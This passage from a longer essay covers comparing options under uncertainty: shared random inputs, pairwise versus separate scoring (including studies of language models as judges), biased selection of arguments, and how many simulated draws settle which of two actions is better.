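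*On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports a less obvious case, from experiments with a typical stock-control model. Running competing policies on the same random inputs produced a negative correlation and so increased the variance. According to Glasserman and Yao, the covariance cannot be negative if both results are increasing functions of the same independent random inputs. Continuity also matters, especially when two designs differ only slightly, because the comparison is most precise if similar inputs lead to similar results. For simulations of events over time, they advise checking what happens when events change order. If one customer arrives just before another in one design and just after in the other, the two runs can diverge, and the shared inputs may then affect them very differently.

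Two techniques that are good on their own can also work poorly together. An analyst can estimate a single system's average more precisely with antithetic variates, running the system in pairs with opposite random inputs so that a lucky run offsets an unlucky one. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* finds that combining this with common random numbers creates unwanted negative correlations between the two systems being compared. Neither technique, nor the combination, is always best, so the paper recommends using pilot runs of both systems to estimate which method gives the smallest variance. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether comparing actions under shared circumstances will help can try a few such circumstances and check whether both actions tend to do well in the same ones.

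### Comparisons that run in a circle

Exact differences in expected utility are always consistent with one another. If A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 3, then A is better than C by 5. But an agent that compares each pair separately and inexactly may judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

One cause is noise, as in the program that drew a new estimate each time. Another is a rule of comparison that ignores small differences. Suppose a tenant takes the cheaper of two flats unless the rents differ by less than £50, in which case the tenant takes the one closer to work. Flat A costs £900 and is 10 minutes away, flat B costs £860 and is 14 minutes away, and flat C costs £820 and is 18 minutes away. A beats B and B beats C, because the rents in each pair differ by only £40. But C beats A, because it is £80 cheaper. If the tenant compares two flats, keeps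 the winner and compares it with the third, the final choice depends on which two were compared first. Repeating the comparisons would average out noise, but it would not remove this cycle.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give circular verdicts when judging other models' answers. Each judge compared answers from three models at a time, seeing every pair in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo gave circular verdicts in about 4% of cases when the three models clearly differed in quality, and in about 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 21 to 23% of cases, whether or not the models were close. Coin tosses would produce a circle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of results are circular, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did barely better than chance on this measure. When Xu and colleagues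 averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over the whole set of instructions, they found no circles among the models themselves. *Who can we trust?* (2026) nevertheless describes inconsistent cycles as a pervasive problem with such judges.

The usual repair is to collect many comparisons and fit a single scale to them. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option i has a strength b(i), and

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(b(j) − b(i)))

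The analyst chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Strengths are numbers on a line, so they cannot form a circle. Xu and colleagues compared every pair among twenty models and fitted this scale. The rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes was 96.4%, up from 95.0% when every model was measured against one fixed opponent. But the fitted scale hides any circle in the results without explaining it. The tenant's three flats would all get the same strength, though they probably aren't equally good.

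### Many options, and costs

Comparing every pair of k options takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, whereas scoring the options separately takes k evaluations (*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Four options therefore need six comparisons or four evaluations, and a hundred options need 4,950 or 100. An agent looking only for the best option needs k − 1 comparisons if it discards the loser each time, but one wrong result may then eliminate the best option. Xu and colleagues reduce the work by comparing a new option first with one in the middle of the existing ranking, then with others closer to its apparent level. This places it among M options in about log₂ M rounds. A commenter on Christiano's post proposed starting with rough separate estimates and refining them only for options whose estimates are close.

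The agent often doesn't have to choose between the two methods, because it can calculate separate totals from the same inputs. If Alice and Bob had a hundred emissions projects, they could agree on one guess at the value of a unit and use it in all hundred totals. Every pair of totals would share the error in that guess, so the ranking would be as good as if they had compared the projects directly, and it could not contain a cycle. The same is true of a simulation that runs a hundred designs on one stream of random numbers.

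Another commenter pointed out that projects also have costs, and the money saved by choosing the cheaper one could do good elsewhere. Suppose X costs more than Y, and the extra money would otherwise do 1.5 units of good. D is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and X is better only if a unit of reduction is worth more than 0.75. The value of a unit no longer cancels, because it has to be weighed against the good the extra money could do, so Alice and Bob can no longer ignore the size of their error. Using a shared guess still helps a great deal, giving the wrong sign about 20% of the time, compared with about 45% for two separate guesses.

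The same difficulty arises whenever options have to pass a fixed standard. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had language models score the same answers translated into 23 languages. The scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale depending on the language, and tended to be higher in languages with less text online. Answers in the same language largely share this error, and models that score on a continuous scale often put more than 90% of pairs in the right order. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every answer that scored above a single threshold, the proportion accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One model ranked a good answer above a bad one in both English and Ukrainian, but gave the bad answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version of the bad answer passed. Likewise,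 an agent that has found the better of two projects doesn't yet know whether either is better than doing nothing, so it has to include doing nothing among the options it compares.

Comparisons can also produce a common scale if they measure how much better one option is. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* considers asking specialists how many times more valuable one piece of research is than another, then deriving a value for each work from the answers. For example, a specialist might compare Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* with a book on intelligent design. The hope is that this is easier than saying what Darwin's book is worth on its own. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* explains that separate scores demand more of the judge, who must be very sensitive for the scores to reveal small differences in quality and very consistent for scores given at different times to be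 comparable, and that these two requirements conflict.

### How people judge one thing and two

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that people can rank two things differently when they see them together than when they see them separately. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the larger one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the larger one. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

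This is a different benefit from the one Alice and Bob would get. Their separate estimates were noisy but unbiased, whereas a buyer who saw only one dictionary gave too little weight to something important. Averaging such valuations would not have corrected that error. Direct comparison can also give a difference too much weight. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who see options side by side overestimate how much the difference between them will matter later. A shopper may pay much more for a slightly better pair of loudspeakers, even though the difference may matter little at home, where there is no other pair to compare them with.

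Exam marking provides a larger test. Separate marks from one trained person can be very noisy. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses ratings of people speaking a second language, for which a single rater's reliability was only 0.371. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that reflects stable differences between candidates, so 1 would mean no random error. In comparative judgement, examiners instead judge which of two pieces of work is better, and a statistical model converts their judgements into marks. In 2019, San Verhavert and colleagues reviewed 49 such assessments and found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

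These figures are good, but largely because each piece is judged many times. By the standard formula for averaging independent ratings, about four raters with a reliability of 0.371 would also reach 0.70 together. Ten to fourteen comparisons per piece require five to seven verdicts per piece, since each verdict covers two pieces. A high reliability for comparative judgement is therefore weak evidence that it is better than separate marking, unless examiners have spent as much time marking the same work separately. This doesn't show that separate marking is more efficient, because the tasks differ and a verdict may be much quicker than a mark. Tom Bramley also showed in 2015 that the reported reliability can be inflated when software chooses each new pair on the basis of earlier verdicts. Reliability also measures only random error, so it can be high when examiners share a bias, such as a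 preference for neat handwriting.

### Tests with language models

Language models make it easy to compare the two methods, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question in both forms thousands of times. The results are mixed, and the details partly explain why.

The largest gain for direct comparison comes from Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 separately, and also judged 7,000 pairs of them directly. Landesberg measured "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge's choices achieved. Separate scores recovered 21.1% and direct comparison 61.2%. The main reason is that the judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so that 60% of pairs tied and the choice between them was random. Among the tied pairs where the reference ratings did favour one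 answer, direct comparison found the better one 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart but did not express the difference in its scores. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 very easy ones, which raise the recovery figures.)

Landesberg also found that a judge's scores can look more useful than they are. In a set of 5,000 prompts, the scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About four fifths of the variation in the reference ratings was between prompts, so a judge could achieve a fairly high overall correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers. Recognising this does not help the judge choose among answers to one prompt, because it adds the same amount to all their scores.

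The gain can be much smaller. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested two recent models on nearly 4,900 records that people had rated. On one measure, direct comparison raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the human ranking from 68.3% to 70.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 68.5% to 70.6%.

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, found no significant difference between direct comparison and separate scoring across twelve openly available models. They measured agreement with experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When models judged the coherence of replies to the same hateful message, the best model reached 0.353 with separate scores and 0.245 with direct comparison. Several other models gave every reply the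 same score, which made separate scoring useless for them. The experts' own preferences came from separate scores, which may have favoured that method. For replies to different messages, the best model's agreement on coherence dropped to 0.076 with separate scores and 0.059 with direct comparison. Agreement may have dropped because errors caused by the message cancel out only when both replies answer the same message, which can happen even if the judge scores each reply on its own.

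Direct comparison did clearly worse than separate scoring in experiments that made an answer more appealing in irrelevant ways. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The model changed its preference in about 35% of cases under direct comparison and 9% under separate scoring. They also gave models pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well. Separate scores tied in 85 to 93% of these cases, but the models declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports a similar effect with recorded speech. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip hardly changed one model's separate scores, but in direct comparison its preference for the padded clip dropped to 0.069, where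 0.5 means indifference.

This is to be expected if shared features cancel. When two answers have the same content, the judge can distinguish them only by tone or silence, and it will do so if it must name a winner. However, separate scores may be robust partly because they are insensitive. A score that rarely changes won't respond to flattery, but it won't respond to a small improvement either, as the ties in Landesberg's data suggest. Which method is better then depends on whether the small differences between the options are mostly real or mostly cosmetic. They are likely to be cosmetic if someone who benefits from the choice has prepared the options.

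Direct comparison also introduces its own error, because one option has to come first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and one of the models favoured the first answer in 21 of the 29 tasks. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and when the models scored them separately, the average scores differed by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale. Most of the inconsistent verdicts therefore probably made little difference to the quality of the answer chosen. Asking in both orders removes much of the position effect, and repeating the comparison reduces the noise, but Yagubyan found that it took 11 verdicts on average for a majority vote to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability.

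Landesberg's results conflict when there are more than two options. In a test with four answers to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible improvement from four separate scores but only 12.3% from all six comparisons, which used more than twice as much text. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% from scores and 68.6% from comparisons. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. In an analysis of 3,741 prompts, almost none of which had all six comparisons, direct comparison did better, by 51.3% to 20.7%.

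## Why one term, or a selection of terms, is not expected utility

Separate estimation and direct comparison both assume that the agent considers a fair sample of the possible outcomes. Often the agent instead considers one striking scenario, multiplies its probability by its utility, and calls the product the action's expected utility.

### One scenario is one term

Suppose a seed merchant tells a farmer that a new crop would earn 300 in a dry summer, that one summer in ten is dry, and that the new crop therefore has an expected utility of 30. The multiplication is correct, but 30 is only the dry-summer term of the new crop's expected utility. The table adds the other summers and the farmer's usual crop, and D is the new crop's expected utility minus the usual crop's.

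| Summer | Probability | Utility of new crop | Utility of usual crop | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.1 | 300 | 220 | +8 |
| Normal | 0.6 | 40 | 50 | −6 |
| Wet | 0.2 | 10 | 35 | −5 |
| Early frost | 0.1 | −20 | 20 | −4 |

The usual crop also earns a lot in a dry summer, because scarcity raises prices, so only 8 of the merchant's 30 counts in favor of switching. That 8 is still the largest contribution in the table, but the three summers nobody mentioned contribute a total of −15. D is therefore −7, and the farmer should keep the usual crop.

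The merchant's figure of 30 is well below the new crop's expected utility, which is 54. The farmer goes wrong by not comparing the 30 with the usual crop's expected utility of 61. Checking the merchant's figures against weather records and market prices would not reveal this mistake, because both figures are right.

One term can settle a choice if the rest could not outweigh it. If the new crop never trailed by more than 8 in the other summers, those summers would contribute at least 0.9 × −8 = −7.2, and the merchant's conclusion would be correct. But the farmer needs to know something about the other summers to establish that limit.

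### More terms, worse answer

The obvious remedy is to count more terms. The LessWrong commenter who argued that a choice depends only on the sign of a difference also gave a sum for which this can backfire:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... sums to about 0.693 when its terms are added in this order. An agent that takes only the first term gets 1, which is too high by 0.31. An agent that adds only the first four positive terms gets 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 1.676, which is too high by 0.98, about three times the first agent's error, even though it used four times as many terms.

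Suppose the full sum, about 0.69, is the expected utility of action A, and action B has expected utility 1.2, so B is better. The agent with one term compares 1 with 1.2 and correctly chooses B. The agent with four terms compares 1.676 with 1.2, chooses A, and loses about 0.51 in expected utility.

Adding more positive terms makes the estimate worse. A million of them sum to about 7.89, while the first eight terms in their original order give 0.635, which is off by only 0.06. The commenter concluded that an agent should aim for the most accurate sum it can get, which may not be the one with the most terms.

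An agent that examines terms of both signs can still be misled if it finds one sign more often than the other. Suppose it takes the largest terms of each sign first, but finds three positive terms for every negative one. After four terms its partial sum is 1.03, and it still correctly chooses B. After 40 terms the partial sum is 1.22, so the agent switches to A, and after 400 it is 1.24. The sum hardly changes after that, so the agent might easily conclude that it had found the answer. If the list of terms were very long but finite, the partial sum would return to the true value only after the agent began to run out of positive terms.

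More terms help, then, if the way the agent finds them does not favour one sign.

### How selections become one-sided

The merchant is the simplest case. Someone who gains from a choice has a reason to look for consequences that favor it, and can report them without saying anything false.

Selection can also happen when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. A drought that makes a farmer rich is easier to picture than a slightly disappointing normal summer, so it comes to mind first. *Strategic Sample Selection* gives an example in which the healthiest patients are the ones who take a new treatment. This makes good outcomes more common but weaker evidence that the treatment works.

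An agent can also bias its search by choosing when to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes a driver whose brakes squeal and who looks for reasons why the car might not need an expensive repair. Whatever reasons the driver finds, the actual policy is never to make expensive repairs, and the driver's safety depends on that policy.

Even a search that draws considerations at random can go wrong in this way. Suppose a decision involves a great many equally weighty considerations, of which 40% favour A and 60% favour B, so B is better. An agent that draws 21 at random and follows the majority will choose A about 17% of the time. A second agent, which hopes for A, draws from the same pool but stops and chooses A as soon as A is ahead. It accepts B only if A has not been ahead at any point in 21 draws. It chooses A about 64% of the time, though every consideration it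 examines is sound.

People vary in how well they correct for selection. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected for it fully, but many stated exactly the beliefs they would hold if they ignored everything they had not seen. In a later version of the paper, Enke describes the second group as using the average of the visible sample to estimate the population average.

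Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same error in an investment game where players could learn from other people's outcomes. The error was more severe when those people were more sophisticated, plausibly because skilled investors avoid more of the bad projects, which makes the outcomes others see less typical. The error was less severe when people's information was more correlated.

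### What a selected argument is worth

The main example in *The Bottom Line* is an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs are evidence of which box it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then lists above it every sign that favours B and none that favour A.

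Yudkowsky points out that the arguer would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first and then writes down an 85% probability for box B. That conclusion is evidence about the diamond, because the number would have been different if the signs had been different.

But the blue stamp is real, and it would be odd to learn of it and conclude nothing. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), considers a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads, given this report, depends on why the reporter mentioned those three tosses.

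Zack Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) works out the cases in the first and last rows below. The middle row applies the same method to a reporter who acts more like an advocate.

| How the reporter chose the tosses | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Settled on these three before seeing any results | 0.89 |
| Names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 0.59 |
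| Names every head | 0.06 |

In the first case, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds become 8 to 1. In the last case, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they fall to 1 to 16. In the middle case, the listener learns only that there were at least three heads. This happens 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it favours tails, so the report is only weak evidence that the coin favours heads.

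A listener who is wrong about how a reporter chooses what to mention can end up very far from the truth. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand tosses will produce about a hundred tails, and a reporter trusted as impartial could mention only those and persuade people that the coin nearly always lands tails. Davis adds that open cherry-picking does less harm than concealed cherry-picking, because listeners can correct for it.

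The strength of an advocate's case is also evidence. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* points out that there are many false claims that someone with ordinary resources cannot argue for convincingly, so a convincing argument is some evidence for its claim. A weak case can count against the advocate's side. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models arguments as random draws around a mean that the listener is trying to estimate. A draw below the listener's current estimate would normally lower it, but can raise it if the listener knows that someone has censored the draws.

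Readers of Yudkowsky's follow-up disagreed about when the discount should begin. One suggested that a listener should lower the probability of an advocate's conclusion as soon as the advocate begins to speak. Another comment under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* answered with an advocate who announces a conclusion and is struck by lightning before arguing for it. The listener has no reason to think the conclusion false, so its probability should stay at about one half. The probability should rise if the arguments presented are better than those an advocate of that skill would have found if the evidence were evenly balanced, and fall if they are worse.

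This is the right test, but it is hard to apply. A farmer who has never met a seed merchant does not know how good a merchant's arguments usually are.

### Should an agent drop a selected argument or discount it?

A commenter on Christiano's post *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* argued that it is sometimes better to leave out a valid argument. Suppose someone who would benefit from your decision gives you one of the very many arguments that could be made on either side. The commenter held that your estimate of expected utility may be more accurate without this argument, even if it contains no mistake. More generally, an agent that can evaluate only a small part of a sum may do best to leave out terms that came to its attention because of their value, if it does not know how strongly their value affected which terms it saw.

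Christiano replied that everyone agrees an agent should respond appropriately to a term it knows is biased. He asked how an agent that does not know this would know to throw the term out. The agent could be sceptical in general and prefer simple estimates where there is much room for bias, but Christiano regarded that policy as part of making a well-calibrated estimate of expected value, not as an exception to it. On this view, the agent should give the argument the weight it deserves, which may be very little.

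Both accept, then, that known selection calls for a correction. The coin example shows how much it matters whether a listener drops the report or discounts it. If the reporter is the advocate in the middle row, the correct probability is 0.59. A listener who drops the report stays at 0.50, and one who takes it at face value moves to 0.89, so dropping it is much better than believing it, but discounting it is better still. If the reporter names every head, however, the correct probability is 0.06, and dropping the report is a serious mistake because it throws away the information that seven tosses were tails.

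Suppose the listener does not know which of the three rules the reporter followed and considers them equally plausible beforehand. Suppose also that the first rule is now to pick any three tosses at random before looking. The listener can work out how probable the report is under each rule and each kind of coin, and combine the results to get a probability of about 0.57 that the coin favours heads. So an agent can correct for selection without knowing exactly how it happened, as Christiano's position requires.

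But the calculation needs a list of possible rules and a judgement of how plausible each one is. The reader was worried about selection of unknown and possibly extreme strength, where the agent has no trustworthy list. Christiano asked how the agent would know to drop the term, and we can equally ask how it would know the size of the discount.

The other disagreement is about whether correcting a noisy estimate is worth the computation. A third participant suggested dropping any term whose average is close to zero and whose estimate is very noisy. The reply was that the agent should instead discount the estimate, moving it most of the way back to what it expected beforehand, and then include it. Suppose the true term is typically about 1 away from zero, in either direction, and the estimate typically misses it by 10. The typical error added to the total is then 10 if the agent includes the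 estimate as it stands, 1 if it drops the term, and 0.995 if it applies the ideal discount. Discounting gives the smallest error, but the improvement over dropping the term hardly justifies any computation. The participant who favoured dropping terms made much the same point, saying that an agent with limited computing power should drop the term and spend the time on improving others. The person who replied had already accepted that such an estimate might not be worth computing.

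I think Christiano is right if the agent can work out a reasonable discount with little effort, but the reader is right if the agent can only count an argument in full or ignore it, as people in a hurry often do. For the farmer, counting the merchant's one comparison in full gives a D of +8, and ignoring it leaves D at zero. The true value is −7, so ignoring the comparison gives the closer estimate.

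An agent that drops arguments because they were selected can become its own clever arguer if it drops only the unwelcome ones. *The Bottom Line* warns against using its lesson this way, since even the cleverest arguer may say the Sun is shining when it really is daytime. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* adds that someone who is annoyed by an opposing argument probably already knows the best arguments for their own side. They have no reason to think the opponent is hiding more evidence for that side, so the opposing argument should keep its weight. Beginners who have heard only one side have much more reason to be suspicious.

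### Working with part of the sum

The quickest check is to ask what the rival action would do in the same scenario. This would have helped the flat buyer and the victim of Pascal's mugging, and asking it once reduced the merchant's figure from 30 to 8. But it corrects the comparison only for scenarios that someone has already raised, so a farmer who checked nothing else would still plant the wrong crop.

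The agent therefore also has to search for other scenarios, and should spend as much effort looking for those that favour one action as for those that favour the other. It should not require equal numbers of each. In the earlier example, where 60% of considerations favour B, an agent that always collected ten for each action would find a tie every time. Equal effort can still produce a biased sample, because one kind of consideration may be easier to find. The agent that found three positive terms for every negative one could have spent as long looking for each kind.

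Another way to balance the search is to hear from two opposed advocates, as courts do. Each has a motive to present whatever the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but that many real problems have more than two sides. If two merchants each promote a new crop, both may fail to mention that the usual crop is better.

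Random selection deals with the problem more directly, because a consideration's value then doesn't affect whether the agent examines it. The farmer could draw ten past summers at random from the weather records and work out what each crop would have earned in them. This removes the bias but leaves noise, and the more widely the results scatter, the more draws the farmer needs. The agent should decide on the number beforehand, or use a stopping rule that allows for repeated looks at the result, since the agent that hoped for A also drew at random. The agent also needs a set of cases to draw from, and its estimate will miss early frosts if the records leave them out.

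Finally, the agent can explicitly allow for the terms it has not examined. Mathematicians split a series into a partial sum and a remainder. Even ten million terms may not bring the partial sum within the desired margin of error (Ximera, an online mathematics textbook), so the agent has to estimate the remainder as well. *Adaptive truncation of infinite sums* (Carvalho, Silva and Moreira, 2022) contrasts two ways of deciding when to stop adding: stopping when the terms look small, and calculating two bounds that the true sum must lie between.

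The first method can fail badly. An agent might add 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 and so on, stopping when the next term is below 0.001. It would stop after 500 terms with a total of about 4.09, even though the remaining terms have an infinite sum.

The second method can settle a choice early. In the original series, the signs alternate and each term is smaller in absolute value than the one before, so the full sum lies between one partial sum and the next. After two terms, the agent knows the full sum is between 0.5 and 1. B is worth 1.2, so B is better, and the agent can stop.

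For an ordinary decision, the allowance is the probability of the states not yet examined, multiplied by the largest difference the actions could make in them. Suppose the farmer knows that, outside dry summers, the new crop never beats the usual one by more than 20 and never trails it by more than 40. With only the dry summer counted, the partial sum for D is 8. The other 90% of cases could add up to 18 or subtract up to 36, so D could be anywhere from −28 to 26, and the merchant's scenario alone doesn't show which crop is better. With the normal and wet summers also counted, the partial sum is −3. The remaining 10% could add at most 2, so D is at most −1, and the farmer can keep the usual crop without working out what a frost would do.

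This method requires a limit on how much the actions could differ in the unexamined states. If the limit is too low, the agent will stop too soon. If it is very high, the allowance for those states stays large even when their total probability is small, and the agent may have to examine nearly every state before it can choose.

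## How many sampled outcomes settle the order

The farmer who draws past summers at random gets an unbiased estimate of D, but still has to decide how many summers to draw. Any agent can estimate D in the same way. It draws a state of the world at random, giving each state its proper probability, and works out u(A, w) − u(B, w) for that state. After n draws it averages these differences, then chooses A if the average is positive and B if it is negative. (Using the same state for both actions pairs the draws, which usually reduces the noise.)

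### The sign settles before the value

Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference from one draw to the next. The average of n independent draws then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which statisticians call its standard error. If the average is roughly normal, the earlier formula becomes

chance of a wrong sign = Φ(−|D| × √n / σ)

The table gives values for a D of 0.2σ.

| Draws | Chance of a wrong sign | Standard error, as a share of D |
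|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 100% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.003% | 25% |

The umbrella problem is almost exactly this case, with a D of 1 and a σ of about 4.9. After imagining 400 afternoons, the walker can be practically certain that the umbrella is the better choice, but the estimate of its advantage could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Reducing the standard error to 1% of D would take 240,000 afternoons.

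Quadrupling the number of draws halves the standard error, which doubles the number of standard errors in D. The sign is wrong only if the error is larger than D, and the tail of the bell curve thins out very quickly over that distance, so the chance of a wrong sign falls much faster than the standard error. In large samples it falls roughly like e^(−nD²/2σ²). With a D of 0.2σ, every further 115 draws make a wrong sign about ten times less likely.

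The number of draws needed grows with the square of σ/D. If D were 0.02σ, the agent would need 40,000 draws instead of 400 to reach 0.003%.

### Ordinal optimisation

Engineers who use simulation to choose between designs for factories, queues or communications networks call this approach ordinal optimisation, because they want the order of the designs and not their exact performance. Glynn and Juneja (2018), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, trace it to 1992, when Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili observed that simulation finds the order of several averages faster than it finds the averages themselves. In 1996 Dai proved, for a broad class of systems, that the chance of picking the wrong design falls exponentially with the number of draws, so each additional batch of the same size divides the chance of error by about the same factor.

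Later work often assumed normally distributed outcomes. Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, derived the exponential rate for much more general distributions. They consider designs that the analyst simulates separately. For two averages to swap places, both have to stray from their true values and meet somewhere in between. Each possible meeting point has its own probability, which shrinks exponentially as n grows, and in a large sample the least improbable meeting point accounts for nearly all the errors. With normal outcomes this gives

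chance of a wrong order ≈ e^(−nG), where G = D² / (2 × (σ_A²/p_A + σ_B²/p_B))

Here n is the total number of draws, p_A and p_B are the shares that go to each action, and σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of their outcomes.

For actions that either succeed or fail, Glynn and Juneja also give a rule for how many draws are enough. If the agent knows that one of two actions succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than the other, 459 draws of each keep the chance of a wrong choice below 1%. About twice as many, 917 of each, keep it below 0.01%.

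A formula that assumes normal outcomes can divide the draws badly when outcomes are lopsided. In one of Glynn and Juneja's examples, three designs fail 92%, 99% and 99% of the time. The best division gives the first design 49% of the draws, but the normal formula gives it 66%. When the failure rates are 50%, 60% and 60%, the two divisions are almost identical. Glynn and Juneja also show that averaging draws in batches, which analysts sometimes do to make them look more normal, leaves the best division unchanged and so does not make the formula more accurate.

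The ideal division also depends on the true values, which the agent is trying to find. With two options and normal outcomes, one method achieves the ideal rate in every problem. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that this is impossible with three or more options, even for methods that adjust the division as results come in. With 100 options, every method has some problem where its error falls at no more than about 63% of the rate an analyst could achieve by knowing the true values and fixing the best division in advance.

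### A rare outcome that reverses the order

Exponential convergence requires independent draws from the right probabilities, a nonzero D, and light-tailed outcomes. Outcomes are light-tailed if the chance of a value beyond x falls at least exponentially as x grows, which is always true of bounded outcomes. Independent draws from the right probabilities can be hard to get if the agent has to take evidence into account, because most of the states it generates may conflict with what it has observed. The theorem also describes only what happens eventually, and the exponential rate can take a very long time to appear.

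Suppose B is better than A by 1 in almost every state, but with a probability of one in a million A is better by 10 million. The expected difference D is then about 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should choose A. If it takes 1,000 draws, it will miss the rare state 99.9% of the time. Every difference it sees is then −1, so it chooses B. Because the differences do not vary, the standard error it calculates is zero, and it has no reason to doubt the result.

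The estimate is still unbiased. About once in a thousand attempts, the agent draws the rare state and estimates D at about 9,999, which brings the average over all attempts to 9.

The true σ is about 10,000, so D is only 0.0009σ. In the umbrella problem, a small D relative to σ would have meant a near tie, where choosing the wrong action loses little. Here the ratio is small because σ is enormous, and the expected loss from choosing wrongly is nine times B's usual advantage. Even with the true σ, the normal formula gives a 49% chance of a wrong sign after 1,000 draws. Cantelli's inequality allows up to 99.92%, and the actual chance in this example is close to that limit.

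Because the outcomes are bounded, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of draws, n. For n up to 10 million, drawing the rare state once is enough to put A ahead, so the chance of ranking the actions wrongly is about e^(−n/1,000,000). The agent therefore needs about 700,000 draws to have an even chance of choosing correctly, and 4.6 million to reduce the chance of error to 1%.

Online advertisers face a milder version of this problem. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, note that perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks on an advertisement, and only a small percentage of those who click buy anything. They show that the wait for a rare reward approximately follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of one divided by the reward's probability. An advertisement that sells something to one viewer in 100,000 needs about 100,000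 viewers per sale. Large advertisers have that many viewers, but an agent that has to imagine or simulate each outcome may not be able to draw that many samples.

If the agent already knows about the rare state, it can calculate that state's contribution to expected utility directly and sample only the rest. If it has some idea which states are extreme, it can also sample them more often than their probability warrants and correct for this afterwards.

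### Heavy tails

In the last example there was a single extreme value, and enough draws would reveal it. With a heavy tail, there is always a rarer and larger value that the agent has not yet seen. Broadie, Han and Zeevi (2007), in *Implications of Heavy Tails on Simulation-Based Ordinal Optimization*, studied outcomes whose chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−ν). If ν is 3, for example, values beyond 2,000 are one eighth as common as values beyond 1,000. The chance of a wrong order then falls only like

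n^(−(ν − 1))

where ν belongs to the option with the heaviest tail. With a ν of 3, the agent needs ten times as many draws to go from a 1% chance of error to 0.01%. For actions that simply succeed or fail, it needed only twice as many.

With heavy tails, a single draw can reverse the order. To move the average by D, its value must be off by about n × D. The chance of this on any one draw falls like n^(−ν), but it could happen on any of the n draws, so the overall chance falls like n^(1−ν). With light tails, a wrong average usually requires many draws to be somewhat off in the same direction, and the chance of that falls much faster as n grows.

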